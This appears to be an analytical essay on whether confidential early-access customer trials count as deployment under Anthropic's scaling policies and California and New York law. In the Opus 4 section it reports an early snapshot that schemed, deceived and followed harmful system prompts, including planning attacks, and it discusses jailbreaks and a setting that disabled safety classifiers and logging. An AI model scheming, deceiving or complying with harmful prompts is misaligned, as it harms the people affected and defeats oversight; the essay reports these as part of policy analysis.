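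### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced two sets of standards. Security Standards protect a model from theft. Deployment Standards keep its use safe, whether by Anthropic's employees or by external users, whom the company identifies as "our users and customers". Version 2.2 (2025) repeats this description of Deployment Standards, but its twelve-entry glossary does not define deployment.

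Other passages imply that deployments vary in scale. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must show by red-teaming that attackers are very unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from any "generally accessible systems". It may give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if it sets criteria for choosing those users and shows that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, protect equally well. For models with advanced cyberattack abilities, it would consider "phased deployments". A footnote covers a model that Anthropic does not deploy publicly but uses for further training or "limited deployments".

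According to the changelog of version 2.0, systems with general access must still pass intensive red-teaming. For "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic requires access controls and monitoring instead. This adds the exception for testing that version 1.0 lacked, and it also treats giving a model to a few chosen users as a deployment. The quoted sentence does not mention customers who are trying out a new model, so the lighter rules cover them only if they count as trusted users or their trials count as safety testing.

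In non-binding plans published the same day, Anthropic gave its Claude.ai website and its API as examples of general access. Early-access customers' use of the API does not count as general access, because Anthropic was describing services that anyone can sign up for, and only a few accounts can reach an unreleased model.

### Which duties come first

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic must meet most of its obligations for a new model before deployment and one important obligation at deployment.

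| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Full assessment of a "notably more capable" model | Ideally within about a month of the model's reaching that standard |
| Decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) on the safeguards the model needs | Before deployment |
| Sharing that decision, with the reports behind it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Before going ahead with deployment |
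| For a model under ASL-3, a check that it does not need ASL-4 | Before deployment |
| Published summaries of the reports | "When we deploy a model" |
| Notice to the US government that a model needs more than ASL-2 | No date |

Version 1.0 had a looser timetable. Anthropic would share test results "promptly" with the board and the trust, without tying this to deployment, and would publish them after deployment, sometimes with a delay.

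Counting early access as deployment would only make Anthropic's pre-deployment duties due earlier, since the company can carry them out without revealing that a model exists. But if Anthropic had to publish the summaries when the first customer got the model, early access could never be confidential, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended.

The footnote on limited deployments mostly resolves the problem. If Anthropic does not deploy a model publicly, it expects that it will "likely" share evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them. This is not a firm commitment, and Anthropic was presumably thinking of models that stay private for a long time, but the footnote ties publication to public deployment only. The safety decision also covers storage, since Anthropic may "deploy or store" a model only if its abilities are far enough below the thresholds or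 the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Anthropic therefore cannot wait until launch to assess a model's dangers.

### The case for counting early access

The wording of version 2.2 supports this argument:

1. A model is deployed when Anthropic's customers or employees use it for anything other than safety testing.
2. Early-access customers are customers, and they use the model.
3. Their use is not safety testing.
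4. The policy makes no exception for use that is brief or confidential.
5. So Anthropic deploys a model when the first customer gets early access, and by then it must have made its safety decision and shared it with the board and the trust.

The account of deployment at the start is an inference, because Anthropic's sentence about customers and employees sets the scope of the Deployment Standards, and a standard could in principle cover uses that nobody would call deployment. The inference is still natural, because Anthropic wrote of "limited deployments" and of deployments to trusted users. Neither phrase would refer to anything if deployment began with a public launch.

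Early-access customers use the model. Rakuten, for example, used Claude Opus 4 on a complex project before the model launched. The customers' own accounts show that most of this use is not safety testing.

The absence of an exception for early access is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may not have thought about early access when it wrote the policy. An exception for a week's trial by a few companies under contract would be reasonable, and a sympathetic reader might read one into the policy. But Anthropic wrote rules for internal use, safety testing, trusted users, partners' computing environments and phased releases, and it had been running customer trials since 2022.

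On balance, the argument succeeds for versions 2.0 to 2.2. Its conclusion still permits early access and lighter safeguards for trusted customers. It mainly requires that the decision come before customers get access.

### Trials, trusted users and small updates

One argument for the opposite reading is that software companies normally test a product with customers before deploying it. Anthropic often describes its own process this way. The Opus 4 system card lists reviews of "actual internal and external pilot usage" among the evidence for its alignment assessment, so Anthropic treats customers' trials as part of evaluating a model.

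Tests are exempt because someone has to use a model to learn whether it is safe, so Anthropic cannot be required to establish its safety first. That reason covers Anthropic's own red-teamers and outside evaluators such as METR, but not Rakuten, which Anthropic could have invited after making its safety decision. The pilot reviews make this distinction slightly less clear, since customers' trials do produce some evidence about safety, but that evidence is a by-product of work the customers do for other reasons. If calling something a trial were enough, the exemption would have no natural limit. It would have covered even the closed test, which lasted months and reached the public through Quora's app.

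Another defence is that early-access customers are trusted users. Many of them, such as Harvey and Shopify, would probably pass Anthropic's vetting. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic considers exemptions for organisations with which it has an established relationship, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have complied with its usage policies.

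However, anyone who relies on this defence concedes that early access is deployment, because the policy's category is "deployments to sufficiently trusted users". Trust changes only which safeguards a customer needs. The category's purpose also fits a coding-tool company poorly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) limits exemptions from the classifiers to users whose legitimate business needs require them, such as a laboratory whose ordinary questions would trigger the classifiers for biological weapons. A coding-tool company has no such need. Cursor's customers can also reach a model through Cursor's menu, as the Honeycomb listing later demonstrated, so trust in Cursor does not establish that everyone who might use the model deserves the same trust.

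The last defence concerns the amount of testing. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 require a full assessment only for a model that is "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model meets that standard if it performs, in fields relevant to the risks, as if Anthropic had trained a comparable earlier model with at least four times the computing power, a measure Anthropic calls effective compute. It also meets the standard if six months' worth of improvements from further training and better prompting have built up since the last assessment. Other models need no further testing, though the RSO may order a full assessment at any time.

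This defence is sound for a minor update. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4, and Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* cites the rule. If an update does not meet the standard, Anthropic does not need to finish a new assessment before customers try it. But the rule covers how much to test and does not define deployment. It does not remove the safeguards either, since Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, like Opus 4. It also does not help with a major new model, for which early access raises the most serious questions.

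### Claude Opus 4

Opus 4 was the first model for which the Deployment Standard required new protections. Anthropic had judged ASL-2 protections sufficient for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had seen some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. After launching that model, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not they turned out to be necessary. The main new protection was a set of real-time classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic supplemented them with slower monitoring, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and a procedure for quick repairs.

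Anthropic called all this a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But its policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a shorter announcement with nearly the same title, restates that rule. Once Anthropic had failed to rule out the danger, any deployment of Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards or an approved equivalent. If early access was deployment, this requirement also covered early-access customers.

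Anthropic does not say whether it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to customers who had Opus 4 before 22 May 2025. Neither of its two detailed ASL-3 reports mentions them, and the system card does not discuss them where it describes how Anthropic decided on the release and tested the safeguards. Anthropic gives no date for their first access or for the decision by the chief executive and the RSO, so outsiders cannot tell which came first.

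The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic switched on its classifiers for early-access customers. It had working classifiers before the launch. It ran a bug bounty with them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested near-final classifiers on a near-final model. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts to get answers to harmful biology questions using known tricks. Anthropic also had a practical reason to use them with early-access customers, because classifiers sometimes block innocent requests and, before launch day, it would have wanted to know how often.

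On the other hand, Anthropic wrote on launch day that it was "now activating the ASL-3 standard as part of launching Claude Opus 4", and called the release its "first deployment" under those protections. Read literally, these statements mean that the standard was not in force for anyone earlier and that Anthropic did not regard customers' trials as deployment. Anthropic can also run the model without the new classifiers. In its tests of plainly harmful requests, it reported a harmless answer 98.43% of the time for Opus 4 alone and 98.76% with the ASL-3 safeguards. The gap is small because the tests covered many subjects. When Anthropic reran the biology questions with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer, a protection that a customer without them would have lacked.

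Both clues are compatible with customers having classifiers for some of the period, so they do not settle the matter. The policy also allowed Anthropic to proceed without the full standard if the chief executive and the RSO approved interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as sending questions on dangerous subjects to a weaker model. They then had to share the plan with the board and the trust. Anthropic has not said whether they approved such measures for Opus 4.

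Which snapshot the customers had also matters. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early one and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic largely blamed a fault it had already noticed, which made the model follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a business uses to tell a model how to behave. Some early versions would plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt called for it. Anthropic traced part of the problem to training data it had accidentally left out, and believed it had largely fixed the fault by the launch. Customers write their own system prompts, so anyone with an early snapshot could easily have triggered the fault. The customers most probably had a later one, since a company deciding whether to adopt a model has little use for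 a version that behaves erratically.

Even if the early-access customers had no classifiers, the added danger was probably small. Anthropic's main worry was a would-be attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards on every question. Anthropic expected a good, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and accepted that risk for a model open to everybody. It said it would regard a failure of the classifiers as somewhat worse than such a day. A few companies without classifiers for a week or two would be a much smaller gap than a failure affecting every user.

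Harm would most likely have come through a stolen key to one of the customers' accounts, the danger Anthropic identifies for its exempted users. It guards against this with vetting, security requirements and a search for leaked keys. If it took the same precautions with early-access customers, it had a good case that they were adequately protected, and it could have made that case with one sentence in either report.

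### Who settles doubts

Anthropic anticipated disputes like this one in versions 2.0 to 2.2. It promised that, where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", it would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Version 1.0 had no such rule among its procedural commitments. It made the RSO responsible for ensuring that Anthropic kept its promises and for reporting each quarter to the board and the trust.

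The rule is practical, since someone has to decide quickly when a launch is near. But it leaves the decision to the two people who approve deployments, and Anthropic did not say who decides if they disagree. The board must approve changes to the policy's text but not new interpretations of it. A ruling that early access is not deployment would therefore have much the same effect as an amendment, and the board might learn of it only if someone raised it.

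Employees could report suspected breaches anonymously, and complaints about the RSO could go to a board member. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. A reviewer with access to the dates could easily establish whether Anthropic made its decision on Opus 4 before the first customer got access.

The ASL-3 reports contain a rare published example of Anthropic interpreting its own policy. The Deployment Standard requires protection that is "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged that this phrase has several reasonable interpretations. It rejected the strictest, which would require safeguards to stop every conceivable path to harm, because the text did not clearly demand this and the policy's stated aim of proportionate measures weighed against burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

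Applied to early access, the same principle of proportion would probably favour leniency, but only weakly. The text does not explicitly say that a trial is deployment, and a short trial carries little risk. The stricter reading would also impose little burden, however. Anthropic would have to make its decision, inform the board and the trust, and settle the customers' safeguards somewhat earlier than it otherwise might, but it could still keep the model confidential until launch.

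Anthropic published no interpretation of how the policy applied to early access, so outsiders had none to dispute. After its October 2024 review, it had said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May, eight days before Opus 4 launched, but neither changelog addresses the meaning of deployment. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had raised the question, or perhaps the RSO had answered it privately and thought the wording clear enough. Anthropic first named different kinds of deployment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

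## Public and internal deployment in the 2026 scaling policy

Until February 2026, the argument over early access was about when Anthropic had to make its safety decision. The decision had to come before deployment, so an earlier deployment meant an earlier decision. Version 3.0 of the policy does not require a safety decision before deployment for each new model. Deployment now mainly determines what Anthropic must publish about a model, and when. Anthropic names two kinds of deployment, public and internal, and a company like Cursor testing an unreleased model does not fit neatly into either.

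Anthropic's safeguards depend less on the word "deployment" than they used to. The company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for systems that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon, with exemptions for trusted users. It must also follow the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports, or report noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones. If early-access customers used a model without classifiers that a Risk Report described as standard, Anthropic would probably have to explain this in the next report.

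### What a Risk Report must cover

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Risk Report covers every model that is publicly deployed when the report is published. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. For other internal models, Anthropic sets no deadline for deciding whether they qualify.

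Anthropic has since changed the scope. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares an internal model with the models in earlier Risk Reports, whether or not those models are public. By version 3.4, Anthropic had also limited the risks that bring an internal model into scope to two: misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. Version 3.0 had referred to all its capability thresholds, which include biological and chemical weapons. The narrower list suits a model that only staff use better than one that customers use, because Anthropic worries more about what an internal model might do inside the company than about employees making weapons.

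Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that a month "seems like quite a while" at the current pace of AI development. The coverage date also makes it matter whether early access counts as public deployment. Opus 5 launched on 24 July, nine days after the August report's coverage date, so on the ordinary view it was not yet a public model. But if the Honeycomb entry in Cursor's menu was Opus 5, some customers had it by 8 July, and the report had to cover it if early access counts.

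### Separate analyses of single models

Because months can pass between Risk Reports, Anthropic also promises to analyse some models individually. It revised this promise in version 3.3. The list of changes for version 3.4 does not mention these rules, so the current wording almost certainly dates from May.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic publicly deploys a model | Discussion due if the model is significantly more capable than "any of the models" in the latest Risk Report | Analysis due if it is significantly more capable than all models whose main risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
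| When Anthropic deploys a model internally | Discussion due within 30 days of determining that the model belongs in a Risk Report | Analysis due within 30 days of determining that its misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those of all models already analysed |
| What Anthropic must publish | How the model changes the analysis in the Risk Report | An analysis of the model's own relevant risks |

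The May wording is clearer. "More capable than any of the models" could mean better than one of them or better than all of them, and the May version says "all." It also sets a higher threshold for a new analysis. Under version 3.0, any model well ahead of Opus 4.6, the best one in the February Risk Report, needed a discussion until the next report came out. Since May, a model must also be well ahead of Mythos Preview to need one, because Anthropic published an analysis of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic avoids repeating itself this way, and readers lose little if the earlier analysis was good.

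In version 3.4, Anthropic defines "highly capable", "significantly redacted" and "marginal risk analysis", but not "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed". It has revised the policy four times since February without defining either term. According to Anthropic, version 3.1 did clarify two passages that readers had pointed out as confusing.

### Public, internal or neither

If early access counts as public deployment, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of a significantly more capable model when the first customer got it. Its next Risk Report would also have to cover any model that customers were testing on the coverage date. The best argument for this view is that the policy has only two categories, public and internal, and customers are plainly outside the company.

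Anthropic's own usage lends some support to the view that a model can be "publicly" deployed without being available to everyone. In the system card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in the online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, Anthropic says that it must publish a discussion "if we release a model" significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report, and that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. It was therefore applying the rule for public deployment to a model that only about fifty organisations could use.

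"Publicly" may still mean "to people outside Anthropic", which would include early access, or "openly", which would exclude it because Anthropic keeps these trials confidential. The contrast with "internally" supports the first meaning, since that word plainly refers to who is using the model. But the rule's purpose supports the second, since, as under the older versions, a duty to publish on a customer's first day would end confidential testing.

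Early access is harder to treat as internal deployment. Testers are closer to employees than to the public in some respects, because Anthropic chooses them, keeps their model secret and can withdraw it. If early access counted as internal, Anthropic would have 30 days to publish after determining that the model was much riskier than earlier ones, but only risks from misalignment and automated research would count. Giving customers access mainly adds the risk that someone outside Anthropic misuses the model, and the rule for internal models would ignore the most serious example, help with biological weapons.

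According to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's new model and safety failures, a setting meant for internal use accidentally turned off the biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting stayed on from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. It also turned off logging, so ordinary monitoring missed the problem. Anthropic's review found no evidence of misuse. The contractors were not early-access customers, but they too worked outside the company and had access that the public did not. The incident is a good reason not to count outsiders as "internal".

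The remaining possibility is that early access is neither public nor internal deployment, because Anthropic wrote the rules with launches and its own staff in mind and overlooked customers' trials. Early access would then create no duty to publish, but the 30-day rule for internal models would apply anyway, since Anthropic's staff normally use a model before customers do. The "internal" and "neither" readings therefore lead to nearly the same result, so the main question is whether early access is public.

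That dispute affects only a few models. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were roughly level with the Fable models of their time, so if Anthropic measures capability roughly as its customers do, neither model probably needed a separate analysis on any reading. The readings differ sharply for a model like Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of everything before it.

### Four hard cases

The table assumes a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public.

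| Case | If early access is public | If early access is internal or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Ten customers test it for five days before launch | Analysis due five days before launch | Analysis due at launch |
| Fifty organisations use it for months without an announcement | Analysis due when the first one gets access | Analysis due only under the 30-day rule for internal models |
| A coding tool shows it to its own users | Analysis due when the coding-tool company gets access | Analysis due when Anthropic lets the tool's users in |
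| Customers test it and Anthropic never launches it | Analysis due when the first customer gets access | Analysis due only under the 30-day rule for internal models |

Anthropic's apparent practice of publishing at launch is sensible when only ten customers have early access for five days. Anthropic would presumably have most of the analysis ready by then, and publishing it early would give it to outsiders less than a week sooner.

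If "publicly" means "openly", fifty organisations could use a secret model for months without triggering the duty to publish. Anthropic could avoid that duty indefinitely by announcing nothing, even if the group grew. The internal rule would help only once Anthropic had determined that the model's misalignment or research risks were much greater, so a biologically dangerous model might need no analysis at all. It would make little sense for the duty to publish to depend on whether Anthropic announces a limited release, so here "publicly" is better read as "to people outside the company".

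Intention matters most in the case of Cursor, the coding tool. When Cursor listed Honeycomb in July, its ordinary users could in principle select the model, and at least one reportedly did. Any of them would call that public. But Anthropic promises an analysis when "we publicly deploy a model", and it presumably meant to open Honeycomb only to its testers. A mistaken listing that lasts a few hours should not trigger a duty to publish. If Anthropic knew that Cursor's users had the model and left it there, as it did with Quora's app in 2023, it would have publicly deployed the model in either sense of the word.

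If the policy is read as applying only once a model launches, the largest gap is for a model that never launches, because it may never get a system card. The Risk Report might not cover it either. Even if early access counted as public deployment, Anthropic would only have to cover the models that customers had on the coverage date, so a model trialed for three weeks between two such dates could be left out of both reports. Most such models are probably too weak to matter much, but the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported could leave a strong one in this position.

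### Mythos Preview between February and April

On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published the new policy and its first Risk Report. The policy had its first test the same day, when Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. The model's system card gives the date of that release. Before the release to staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before using a model internally.

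The Risk Report had to cover Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had already determined that the model posed significant extra risks. The special review suggests that Anthropic suspected such risks, but that falls short of a determination, and most of the model's testing had presumably not been done yet. Under the current wording, a coverage date some weeks earlier would have excluded the model.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the date of the first outside use. That use probably began on or before 24 March, and certainly no later than the 26th, when a spokesperson confirmed the trials to Nolan. With the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and a separate report on the risk of the model acting autonomously against an organisation's interests. It is unclear when staff finished that assessment.

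Whether Anthropic published on time depends on the reading:

- If early access is public deployment, Anthropic was at least 12 days late, and probably two weeks or more. The analysis was due when the first customer got the model, and it came out on 7 April.
- If early access is internal deployment, or neither, Anthropic had 30 days from its determination about the model's risks. It met the deadline if it made that determination on 8 March or later. The policy does not require Anthropic to disclose the date, so outsiders cannot check.
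- If public deployment began with the announcement, Anthropic published on the day the analysis was due, as long as it had not already missed the deadline for internal models.

The online post about the risk discussion argues that Anthropic missed its deadline. It takes the system card to mean that Anthropic regarded the model as publicly deployed by 7 April, and also cites evidence about the launch partners. The argument is strong for the testers who joined Project Glasswing, because if they were part of a public deployment in April, their position in March differed only in the lack of publicity.

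Anthropic can still answer that "publicly" refers to publicity. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the company could have postponed its analysis by postponing the press release. Anthropic probably followed the rule as it understood it but missed the deadline under the more natural reading. The harm was small, since the published analysis concerned a model that a limited group had used for a few weeks.

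The separate report also shows that the rule has little to do with customers. In it, Anthropic considers a model that could exploit or manipulate the systems of an organisation that relies on it, and notes that its own staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had "released to date", again treating the limited release as a release. Customers would have added to the risk mainly through misuse, which belongs in the system card.

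### Why the policy did not restrict Mythos

In the system card, Anthropic says it decided to withhold the model from general release because of a "large increase in capabilities", and that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". One reader, responding to the essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, offered two interpretations. A pessimist would conclude that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, and a more charitable reader that the model had passed the policy's checks and Anthropic was holding it back over a specific threat.

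The charitable reading is closer, but the policy's subject matter explains more than either. Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at cyberattacks. The thresholds in version 3 cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyber abilities. Earlier versions had placed cyber operations under "active assessment" without making them a formal category. GovAI noted that version 3.0 dropped these references, and suggested that Anthropic might have come to think cyber operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

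The policy did not cause Anthropic's most cautious release decision of the spring. This counts against the idea that the RSP controls releases, though it suggests that Anthropic will act carefully without a rule. It is also a reason to treat deployment and safety as separate questions, since the duty to publish would have been the same if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone who asked.

### Model 2

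Outsiders know more about Model 2, which customers have apparently never used, than about most models in early access. Anthropic described the unreleased model in its August Risk Report, and told Axios that it trains many "exploratory versions" it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding and other agentic work.

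On CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and development, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic considers this improvement smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

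Because the gains were uneven, it is uncertain whether Anthropic had to cover Model 2 or chose to, as the policy permits. Either way, the system worked well here, because a strong model was doing a lot of work inside the company and the public might not have known it existed without the Risk Report. GovAI had predicted this benefit in March, pointing out that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

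Model 2 also weakens the best objection to treating early access as public deployment, which is that having to publish an analysis would end confidential testing. Anthropic published its analysis of Model 2 under a code name, with no product name, price or launch date, and could do the same before giving a model to customers. Competitors would learn that a stronger model existed, and investors and journalists would speculate, but Anthropic accepted both consequences in August. Now that it has published this analysis, it could probably also let customers test Model 2 without having to publish a separate one, under any interpretation of the policy.

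Early-access customers are harder to find in these documents. In the contents of the August report, Anthropic distinguishes internal from external usage and has headings on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment. The headings of its opening and its chapter on misalignment do not mention early access. In the appendices to the February report, Anthropic listed its models by release date, which suggests that it thinks of a model as entering public use at release. The system card for Opus 5 comes nearest to discussing these customers, but Anthropic uses pilot users' comments there as evidence of how the model behaves and does not treat their trials as a form of deployment with its own safeguards.

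### Fewer fixed triggers

The gap over early access is a minor effect of a broader change in how the policy works. Older versions required a given set of safeguards once a model reached a given capability. Version 3 relies more on regular reports and Anthropic's own judgment.

Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had expected capability thresholds to be clear moments at which it could act and persuade others to follow, but found them far more ambiguous. In biology, its models pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because newer models had appeared before the trial ended. It also argues that a single company can't meet some of the strictest requirements, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND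 that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to GovAI, is that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or buy very expensive protection, the company has a motive to decide that its model has not crossed it. A company that only has to describe the risk can be more candid.

Its two researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, nevertheless disliked the update at first and came round to it only after closer study. Their main remaining objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so it ends up "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, although since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. They also doubt that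 a report admitting unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction as a pause. They would have liked firmer commitments, such as requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability. Under such a rule, what counts as deployment would matter as much as it did under the older versions.

Later events give some support to both sides. GovAI feared that dropping the commitment to pause would make risky deployments more likely, yet in November Anthropic paused its general releases. This pause was probably voluntary. Version 3.1 had made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. But the incentive GovAI described remains. The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic determines that the model is much riskier, so a company in no hurry to publish has a reason to delay that decision.

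Anthropic's case against fixed triggers is persuasive for capabilities, because it is hard to measure whether a model could, for example, substitute for a rare weapons expert. The case does not apply to access, because Anthropic has a record of the day it first gave a customer access. It could give early access the same 30 days it gives internal models, starting on that day. The usual trial before a launch would then need no extra publication, while the fifty organisations with a secret model would get an analysis within a month.

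## What counts as deployment in law

Anthropic can define deployment in its own policy, but not in law. Legislators in California and New York have defined "deploy", and both definitions exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a concept from product law, "placing on the market", which depends on commercial supply.

A coding-tool company might get an unreleased Claude model through the API two weeks before launch, both to evaluate the model and to have its own product work with it on launch day. In California and New York, whether Anthropic has deployed the model depends on which purpose is the main one. In Europe, it depends more on whether the access is commercial.

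The state-law duties fall on Anthropic, not on the company using its models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a firm that only uses or builds on other developers' models, for instance through an API, is not a frontier developer under New York's law. California's definition also excludes such firms because it covers only those who train frontier models.

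### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic handles legal definitions in documents separate from the RSP, and gives the term "catastrophic risk" as an example. The RSP uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of existential threats. California's SB 53 sets a fixed and much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

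The main separate document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and cyberattacks, the last of which the RSP's current thresholds omit. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements", which presumably include those of New York and the EU.

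Unlike the RSP, the framework has legal force. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the embarrassment would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

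Anthropic's public account of the framework does not explain how the framework treats early access. Anthropic seems to regard launch and deployment as the same moment, since it writes that it releases system cards "when we launch new models" and proposes a federal rule under which developers would publish them "when models are deployed". The framework could not narrow the legal definition of deployment, but Anthropic could use it to promise more than the law requires for early-access customers, and that promise would be binding.

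### California

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The definition of deployment sets no minimum number of users and does not mention payment or publicity. Project Glasswing was therefore a deployment under SB 53 if Mythos Preview passed the computing threshold, as it very probably did. The RSP's definition, unlike SB 53's, includes the word "publicly", which makes a limited release hard to classify.

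The legal definition of deployment excludes access that a developer grants "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The legislature did not limit this exclusion to safety evaluation, so an early-access customer's benchmarks of legal work or programming should qualify as evaluation. The exclusion therefore gives Anthropic more latitude than the RSP's older exemption for safety testing.

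In the example, finding out how good the model is counts as evaluating it. Getting the product ready doesn't count as evaluating or developing the model, because the company is developing its own software, and combining a model with other software is one of the uses that make up deployment. The purpose that matters seems to be the developer's, since the phrase describes why the developer makes the model available. But Anthropic almost certainly knows what the company wants the model for.

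In practice, evaluation and integration overlap. A coding-tool company can't evaluate a model properly without connecting it to its product, and Cognition judges new models by a real day's work. If the engineers report faults that Anthropic can still act on, and nobody outside the company uses the model, evaluation is probably the primary purpose, even if the engineers spend half the fortnight on integration. If the company has already decided to adopt the model, and Anthropic is only giving it time to prepare, Anthropic deploys the model on the first day of access.

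That date determines when Anthropic must publish a transparency report, which is due before or at the same time as deployment. The report must give:

- the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, with any general restrictions on its use;
- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- for a large developer such as Anthropic, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part outside evaluators played and any other steps it took under its framework.

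A system card is enough if it contains everything the law requires in the report due at deployment. If the company's trial were a deployment, Anthropic would have to publish the card two weeks early and announce the launch date in it. It could redact trade secrets, but it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, so the model's existence would be public anyway. The legislators probably expected deployment and release to happen on the same day, since they required the report to include a release date.

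SB 53 was already in force when selected organisations began using Mythos Preview in March 2026, apparently at least two weeks before Anthropic published the system card. If Anthropic gave them the model mainly so they could secure their own software, the report the law requires was due when they got access, and it came late. If Anthropic mainly wanted them to try out the model, as its spokesperson's words suggest, the report was due only when that purpose changed, perhaps on the day of the announcement. Partners had already found software flaws by April, which suggests the first purpose, but outsiders would need to see the agreements to know.

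Some duties apply whether or not a model has been deployed. Anthropic must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A customer's evaluation is neither deployment nor internal use, so the publication duty and the summary requirement don't cover it. The law doesn't limit how long an evaluation can last, so fifty companies could evaluate a model for a year without triggering a transparency report, as long as evaluation was the main purpose.

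Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find a similar weakness in the rules on staff use. Both states require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. They argue that rules that treat deployment as a stage after development work poorly for a system that does useful work while its makers are still developing it. A model in early access also does useful work during development, but for someone outside the company.

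### New York

The definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's word for word, including the exclusion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' transparency reports identical. The example therefore has the same result in New York if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

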